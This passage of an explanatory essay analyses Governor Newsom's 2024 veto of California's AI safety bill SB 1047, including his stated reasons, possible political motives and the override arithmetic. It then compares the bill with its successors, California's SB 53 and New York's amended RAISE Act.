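Ion Stoica had expected Chinese open models to overtake American ones if the bill passed. They took the lead even though it failed. In July 2026 the startup Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, the largest American open-weight model up to that point, but according to an article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), there were still few comparable models from outside China. SB 1047 cannot have caused this gap, though it might have widened it if it had become law.

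## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what did later laws keep?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. He had to veto the bill to stop it, because a California bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it in time (Lazzaro, 2024, *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills*). In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom gave several reasons but did not mention open source, derivative models or the shutdown requirement.

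### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom (2024) objected that the bill used a model's cost and computing power, rather than "the system's actual risks", to decide whether the law should cover it. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more dangerous.

This was a real weakness in the bill, as the cheaper models of 2026 showed. But a law covering smaller models would have put duties on many more startups and open-weight developers, whose burdens the campaign complained about. Newsom did not propose such a law, and in the same paragraph he worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public.

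He also complained that the bill ignored where and how people used a system, for example whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Under a rule based on use, a hospital using a model to recommend treatments would face stricter requirements than a shop using the same model to sort its email. Such a rule makes sense for preventing accidents and bad decisions, but it does little against someone who downloads a model to attack a power network, since an attacker will not follow the rules for power companies.

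A rule based on use would also have helped open-weight developers, who can't know where other people will run their models, because most of the duties would have fallen on whoever deployed a copy. Newsom's argument therefore supported the campaign's position on derivatives, whether or not he had derivatives in mind.

Newsom's claim that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" was only partly fair. A developer would have had to test a covered model even if customers used it only for email, but the tests concerned catastrophes, and the bill would not have held the developer responsible for mistakes in sorting email.

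Newsom's last objection was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably a study of how AI's abilities were developing. He pointed to guidance that the federal US AI Safety Institute was preparing on national security risks, and to his own agencies' work on threats to California's infrastructure. The evidence was thin in 2024, particularly on whether safeguards could survive fine-tuning. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and might have to act without Congress, and he did not say how much evidence would be enough.

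### What he said about open source

On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed the bill with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at the company's Dreamforce conference. According to Lazzaro, who quoted TechCrunch's report, Newsom said SB 1047 was challenging because of its potentially outsized impact "and the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

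This is the best public evidence that the campaign's main argument had reached Newsom. But he did not say which provision worried him or whether he had considered the August amendments, which narrowed both the shutdown requirement and the developer's responsibility for derivative models.

Newsom gave other reasons in the same conversation. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he feared losing California's dominance in AI and was weighing which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". In the veto message, he again favored focusing on demonstrable risks but did not mention the open-source community.

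Newsom presented himself as undecided. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) describes him backstage at an AI conference, listening to two leaders in the field argue for and against signing. He told the newspaper that the outcome of a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was". If he was serious, private conversations in the last days of September may have mattered more than months of public letters.

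### Who or what persuaded him?

Opponents of the bill quickly credited the open-source campaign. In *A victory for innovation and open source*, Andrew Ng named several people as instrumental in defeating the bill, including Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yann LeCun of Meta. Campaigners like to think they won, so this praise is weak evidence of why Newsom vetoed the bill. Roll Call reported that Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with economic growth and "freedom to compute", but the part it quoted did not mention open source.

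Pressure from Congress is another plausible explanation. Zoe Lofgren had written to Newsom and personally contacted state lawmakers before a key vote, according to a Politico article reposted by meetrajeshwar. Nancy Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, praised him less than an hour after the veto, which shows that she liked the result but not that she influenced it. According to the article, many people saw her opposition as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who was expected to compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. If they were right, her opposition had little to do with downloadable models.

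Newsom also had broader reasons to listen to the technology industry. California's budget depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, whose earnings rise and fall with the industry. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill facing so much organised local opposition from the industry that caused the largest swings in that revenue. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, thought a governor considering a run for president would fear angering technology donors.

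Newsom also had personal ties to the industry. The Los Angeles Times reported that Benioff is godfather to his oldest child, and that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. In August 2024, while the legislature was debating SB 1047, Newsom and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia signed an agreement to train students, teachers and workers in AI, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

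But Newsom did not always side with technology companies. That year he signed a bill limiting addictive social media feeds for children, although two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, opposed it. He also signed laws against election deepfakes. The companies may have fought harder over SB 1047 because, with no federal law in place, it would have become a de facto national standard, as Brice (2024) noted in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*.

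Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blames the industry's fear of liability. That explanation overlaps with the open-source one, because an open-weight developer could have been liable for copies that other people had altered. But companies that kept their models private also disliked liability, so the derivative provision can't explain all of the industry's resistance.

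In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi did not believe that the veto message gave the governor's real reasons. He pointed out that Newsom would have been less likely to sign a bill with a lower threshold, or none at all, so the complaint that the bill left out smaller models could not have decided the matter.

Newsom's later conduct supports thezvi on this point. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. Those duties are the same whether customers use a model in a hospital or a shop. Newsom was apparently willing to accept the method of selecting models that he had criticised a year earlier, once the law required much less of their developers. His request for more evidence fits his conduct better than that criticism does, since he commissioned an expert report and then signed a bill that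 followed it.

SB 53 does not show how much open source mattered to Newsom, because it dropped the derivative provision, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unsafe releases all at once. A bill that kept strict duties for closed models but excused developers from responsibility for other people's copies would have been a fairer test. If Newsom had signed it, the open-source objection would look decisive, while a second veto would be better explained by general opposition to liability.

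Records from Newsom's office could also help explain the veto. Drafts of the veto message might show whether somebody removed a passage about open source, and his staff's analysis of the bill might show which provisions troubled them. A log of his calls in late September would show whom he spoke to last. Requests for amendments would be even more useful, because they would show what he needed changed before he could sign.

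When Newsom vetoed a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks that same weekend, he wrote that he had offered several amendments and that the bill's backers had not accepted them. But Wiener complained that the governor's office had not given him its criticisms of SB 1047 while there was still time to act on them. If that is accurate, Newsom either reached his objections late or did not expect amendments to satisfy him.

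### Wiener's reply and the votes for an override

Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of powerful companies. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he argued that voluntary safety commitments were unenforceable and that developers now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Wiener also thought Newsom contradicted himself by saying that the bill went too far and not far enough. But a law can cover too few models and still demand too much from their developers. Wiener made a stronger point when he noted that Newsom now agreed with him about the danger and about California's right to act.

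State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because some of the world's leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement was a good reason to take the bill seriously, but it did not provide the study of AI's progress that Newsom wanted.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house but did not. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* noted that an override would have been unusual. In August, the bill had received 30 votes in the 40-seat Senate, more than the 27 needed for an override, but only 48 of the 54 needed in the 80-seat Assembly. Supporters would have had to win over six Assembly members who had opposed the bill or not voted, and all 48 who had backed it would have had to defy the governor over a bill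 that had already divided Democrats.

### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state design better safeguards. One of the academics he chose to lead the work was Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In a Politico article, Teri Olle, whose organisation had sponsored the bill, said it was ironic to give the task to people who had been so outspoken against it, and the bill's supporters pointed out that Li had an AI startup. Li replied in the article that sensible safeguards required involving people who build AI, including those in universities and startups.

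The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations, with transparency as the main way to make developers safe and accountable.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) credits the group with "sound principles". The law's findings favour public information about what models can do, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents and targeted rules that balance AI's benefits against its risks. These measures all help outsiders learn about a danger, but none prevents a developer from publishing a model it knows to be dangerous.

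### What SB 53 kept

Wiener wrote SB 53 after consulting the industry and Newsom's administration, according to Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025). The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, and Newsom signed the final one on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, to summarise their risk assessments and the results. A developer counts as large if it has over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Smaller companies that cross the computing threshold publish a much simpler report. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so it could cover a model that cost $90 million to train.

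The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, even on their own servers. It does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it does not give the original developer a duty of care over other people's fine-tunes.

It does apply to open-weight releases, because "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. A developer that publishes a covered model's parameters must therefore publish the accompanying report. The plan must cover the security of "unreleased" parameters, so a developer is still free to release them.

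SB 53 also addresses the computing power inherited from a model's original training, which caused trouble in SB 1047. Suppose someone downloads a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning it. The altered model is still a frontier model because its total includes the original training. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used enough computing power to reach the threshold, so the person who fine-tuned the model almost certainly has no duties under the law. The original developer does not have to publish a new report either, because someone else made and released the altered version.

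SB 53's reporting rules may leave developers with some responsibility for modified copies. A developer must tell the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk to which the developer's own release contributed. SB 1047's final text required reports only on the original model and on derivatives under the developer's control, but SB 53 has no such limit. The original developer might therefore have to report a catastrophe caused by someone else's modified copy, though a court could decide that the copy was no longer one of "its" models.

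SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own published plan. If the company promises in its plan to test whether fine-tuning can make a model dangerous before publishing the parameters, skipping that test would break the law. But the company could leave the promise out, because SB 53 sets no standard for what the plan must achieve. The committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

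The legislature acknowledged Newsom's worry about smaller models in a finding that they may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year after consulting the open-source community and others, but only the legislature can adopt the changes.

### New York's ban on unsafe releases

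New York came closer to reviving part of SB 1047. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

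The bill's definition of critical harm closely resembled California's. It covered deaths or serious injuries to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by the developer's use, storage or release of a model. Because the definition included release, the bill could have stopped a company from publishing the parameters of a model that others could easily turn into a weapon.

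The technology industry lobbied against New York's bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul at first proposed replacing nearly all of it with a version of California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, which gave New York another reason to stay close to California's approach. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, after legislators agreed to amend it.

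*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the revised law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier version and replaces it with rules modelled on SB 53. It drops the ban on unsafe releases, adds no shutdown requirement, and gives the original developer no duty of care over other people's fine-tunes.

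New York's version is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours and describe their safety measures "in detail". A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and the people officials can contact, so it is not a safety test of the model.

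The amended law is friendlier to developers on misuse than SB 1047 was. It expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person may be responsible for the harm, so a company that published a model could blame a stranger who removed its safeguards. The argument might fail, and a company could also have made it under SB 1047, but that bill would also have required the company to take precautions against such a person in advance.

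### Opponents of the new bills

The companies that fought SB 1047 put up less public resistance to SB 53. Politico reported that major AI labs did not publicly oppose it, and Anthropic supported it. The committee's summary of the opposition lists only trade associations, not Meta or Andreessen Horowitz. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted amendments. Meta was a member of the Chamber of Progress in 2024, so it did not need to lead the opposition under its own name.

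By then, legislators had removed much that companies might have disliked. To address opponents' concerns, they had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Andreessen Horowitz also put money into elections, including $25 million that its founders gave to a pro-AI political fund. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees that can raise unlimited sums. In November 2025, while the RAISE Act awaited Hochul's decision, the network announced it would campaign against Bores.

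A legislator thinking of proposing another ban on unsafe releases would have noticed the network's announcement that it was targeting Bores. The announcement does not prove that the ban was the reason, since his bill also contained disclosure rules and penalties that the network's backers might have disliked.

### The power network attack under the later laws

In the earlier example, a stranger used an altered copy of a model to cause a $600 million blackout. That example shows how much SB 1047 differed from the two later laws. Suppose the original developer is large enough for both later laws to apply in full.

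| | SB 1047, enrolled bill | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down copies the developer controls | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Duty of care over the stranger's copy | Yes, mostly before release | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Damage needed to count as catastrophic, apart from deaths and injuries | $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
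| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $15 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a blackout that causes $600 million of damage counts as a catastrophe only if it also kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Even then, the state could penalise the developer only for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a misleading statement about the risk, or breaking its own plan, and not for publishing the model carelessly.

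The power company could still sue the developer for negligence, because both laws leave existing rights and remedies in place. It could use the developer's published risk assessments as evidence of what the developer knew before the release. But it would have to persuade a court that the developer owed it a duty to guard against a stranger's modifications. SB 1047 would have written that duty into law.
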